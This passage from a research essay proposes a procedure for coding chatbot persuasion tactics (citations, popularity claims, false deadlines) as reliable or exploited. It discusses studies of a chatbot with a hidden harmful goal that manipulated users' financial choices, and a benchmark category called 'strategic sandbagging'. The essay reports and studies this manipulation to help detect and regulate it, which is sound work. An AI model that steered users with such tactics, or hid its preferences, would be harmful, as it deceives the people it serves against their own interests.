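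When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to put objectivity, completeness and the user's autonomy first, its scores for emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence fell, as they should. But its scores rose for "strategic sandbagging", which means hiding a preference behind apparent neutrality, and for "obfuscation", which includes failing to give a clear verdict for two turns. The researchers think the model may have become more cautious. If so, the benchmark's rules penalised it for restraint it had been told to show.

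The judge's total scores correlated with those of human annotators at 0.459, after the researchers adjusted for some annotators scoring much higher than others. The researchers call this strong evidence that the judge is reliable, but at that level the two sets of scores share only about a fifth of their variation. They also report that simulated users resisted less in conversations with more authority faking. But the same judge scored both the tactic and the resistance, so its overall assessment of a conversation could have affected both scores.

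### A proposed coding procedure

A coder could build the question about what the influencer would have said into the study itself. The following procedure is a proposal, not an established method:

1. **Name the shortcut that the tactic acts on.** For citations, it is roughly "if there are sources, somebody has looked this up". If the coder can't name one, as with nagging, she records the tactic as pressure and goes no further.
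2. **Estimate the cue's validity in that setting.** She collects the assistant's ordinary answers to questions of the same kind, works out which were right from information outside the conversation, and counts. She also checks whatever the cue directly indicates, such as whether the sources exist.
3. **Have the same model argue for the better option and for the worse one**, with otherwise identical instructions, and compare how often the tactic appears.
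4. **Tell some users about the tactic** and see whether they still rely on it.
5. **Code the tactic as reliable, exploited or undecided.**

Step 2 shows whether it is reasonable for users to rely on the cue. Step 3 is still needed because a chatbot that earns commissions can have a good record.

A tactic counts as reliable if it appears clearly more often for the better option, indicates what it seems to indicate, and survives step 4. To code it as exploited, the coder needs evidence that it appears at least about as often for the worse option and that users rely on it. She also needs some evidence from outside the experiment, because an honest assistant might cite just as many sources if a researcher ordered it to defend a bad fund. This could be a sign that the assistant pushes one side in real use whatever the evidence, such as a hidden instruction or a commission. The rest of the message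 matters too. If the model cites sources for the worse fund but also warns that the fund's charges are high, the citations have done little harm. A tactic that meets neither standard is coded as undecided.

Step 3 has a partial precedent. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), researchers tagged 3,563 persuasive conversations for 14 features. Some persuaders were people and others were language models. The people made more false statements overall, but how many more depended on whether the position they had to defend was true, which an overall average would have hidden.

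### An example with two funds

Suppose that researchers invent 100 pairs of funds. The two funds in a pair hold the same shares, but one charges 0.2% a year and the other 1%, so the cheaper fund is better for anyone. The model writes one argument for each fund, which makes 200 arguments. The company that runs the chatbot earns a commission on the dearer funds, and a test with savers has shown that they respond to all four of the tactics below:

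| What the argument does | Shortcut it acts on | For the better fund | For the worse fund | Validity | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites sources | Cited advice is researched advice | 90 of 100 | 88 of 100 | 0.51 | Exploited |
| Points out that the fund charges less | Low charges leave more money | 85 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 0.96 | Reliable, if it survives step 4 |
| Says that most savers choose the fund | Popular products are good | 40 of 100 | 33 of 100 | 0.55 | Undecided |
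| Says that the offer closes on Friday | Scarce things are worth having | 12 of 100 | 31 of 100 | 0.28 | Exploited |

The validity of citations is 90 / (90 + 88), or about 0.51. Allowing for chance in a sample of this size, it could be between about 0.48 and 0.53, so even at the top of that range citations give the saver hardly any information. The validity of the remark about popularity could be between 0.46 and 0.64, so the remark might be worthless or fairly useful, and the researchers would need a larger sample of arguments to find out.

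The citations would have looked much better if judged by step 2 alone. If the chatbot normally recommends the better fund nine times out of ten, then about 90% of its recommendations with citations are right, compared with about 88% of those without.

The code applies to the impression of the fund that the number of citations creates. If the sources are real and each supports its sentence, a saver who opens them may still learn something true, and the coder should record that separately.

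### What happens when users are told

Step 4 resembles an experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, in which 488 US adults asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they felt unsure about. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful goal, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. After its third reply, 238 participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative, and from then on a tag marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic. They could click the tag to see the relevant phrase, the name of the tactic, how it might affect them and which hidden motive it served. The labels came from the chatbot's own plans, because the researchers had tried and failed to detect tactics from the text.

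The 250 people who saw no warnings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale. Those who saw warnings moved 3.3 points. They also gave the chatbot 3.5 out of 7 for good intentions, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and rated its advice as more biased. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their opinions.

Lower trust was warranted in this case because the chatbot had a harmful goal. The warned group also marked it down more for ethics than for capability, so they weren't simply giving it low scores for everything. But the experiment didn't include an honest chatbot, so it can't show whether the warnings would have made people distrust one just as much. The experiment's list of 17 tactics includes appeals to authority, which an honest adviser also makes. The researchers adapted their chatbot from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which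 included two versions without manipulation, so they could have made this comparison.

By the end of the study, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start, and the belief that assistants have their users' interests at heart fell further among those who had seen the warnings. But the researchers measured this after telling everyone about the hidden goal, so the fall may be a reaction to learning about the goal rather than to the tags.

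The warnings also revealed both the tactic and the goal behind it. Someone who learns that her adviser's goal is to get her to take risks has a reason to doubt all of its advice, whatever tactics it uses. So the experiment is strong evidence that disclosure protects people from a manipulative chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they stopped relying on the cues that the tags pointed out.

Step 4 would therefore need four groups, so that an honest and a manipulative chatbot could each be tested with and without warnings that name only the tactic. If warned people discount what the honest chatbot says as heavily as what the manipulative one says, the warnings have caused general distrust. If they discount only the manipulative one, they can tell the difference. Using a single chatbot, researchers could also warn people about a tactic that step 3 had shown to be reliable. For example, a saver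 who learns that the assistant mentions charges to persuade her has no good reason to ignore them.

Reading people's replies would not be enough to tell whether the chatbot had influenced them. In the warned group, 40.5% of messages showed no resistance and only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives, but the group as a whole changed little.

### Where the procedure fails

The worked example was easy because one fund in each pair was plainly better. In the Google DeepMind experiments, one fund offered safety and the other a chance of higher returns, and the supplements and public policies involved similar trade-offs. *CogManip*'s instructions for generating shopping scenarios even rule out an obviously superior option. Where informed people disagree about which option is better, the coder cannot identify a worse one for the comparison. The coder can still check whether the deadline is real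 or whether most savers do choose the fund, but a model can mislead with true statements. Coders would have to leave many political conversations undecided.

The people who decide which option is better may share the users' shortcuts. Suppose that raters pick the fund with the more convincing arguments. If citations impress them, as they seemed to impress visitors to Search Arena, the fund whose arguments have more citations will tend to win, and citations will then look like a valid cue. Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove the problem, since the judge in the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues favoured long critiques. Researchers can avoid this by deciding in advance which option is better, using information that the model's arguments can't affect, such as a table of charges.

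Validity measured in a laboratory may not hold where people actually use chatbots. Participants in the policy experiments could not leave the browser window, so that they wouldn't discover the campaign groups were fictitious. At home, the saver could look up a fund or ring her brother, but she might also be tired or have been talking to the same chatbot for months. King also notes that behaviour in the study does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. Researchers could reduce the gap by taking their questions from real conversations, but they can't ethically push real savers towards bad funds.

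### The harm condition in European law

As Akbulut and colleagues describe it, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities only if these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The procedure has no such condition. The European Commission's guidelines on the article can explain how to apply the harm condition but can't remove it.

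The condition leaves out some exploitative tactics, such as those of a chatbot that earns commission on a fund that happens to be good. If the chatbot steers $10,000 of a customer's savings into a fund that charges 1% a year rather than one that charges 0.2%, she would be about $3,800 poorer after twenty years, and a court might have to decide whether that loss is significant.

A harmful outcome doesn't show that the tactics were manipulative, since honest advisers sometimes recommend funds that collapse. Requiring harm only reduces the number of cases in which someone has to decide whether the tactics were manipulative.

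The Google DeepMind team argues against waiting for harm because a developer can observe a model's behaviour before release but not the damage that may follow, and because many small harms can add up to a large one. The company still uses a harm threshold in its safety framework, which King says now has an exploratory warning level for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm.

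If a study recorded the code for each tactic and its cost to the user in separate columns, a regulator could look for exploited tactics that had cost people a lot of money, and a developer could look for those that hadn't cost anyone anything yet.
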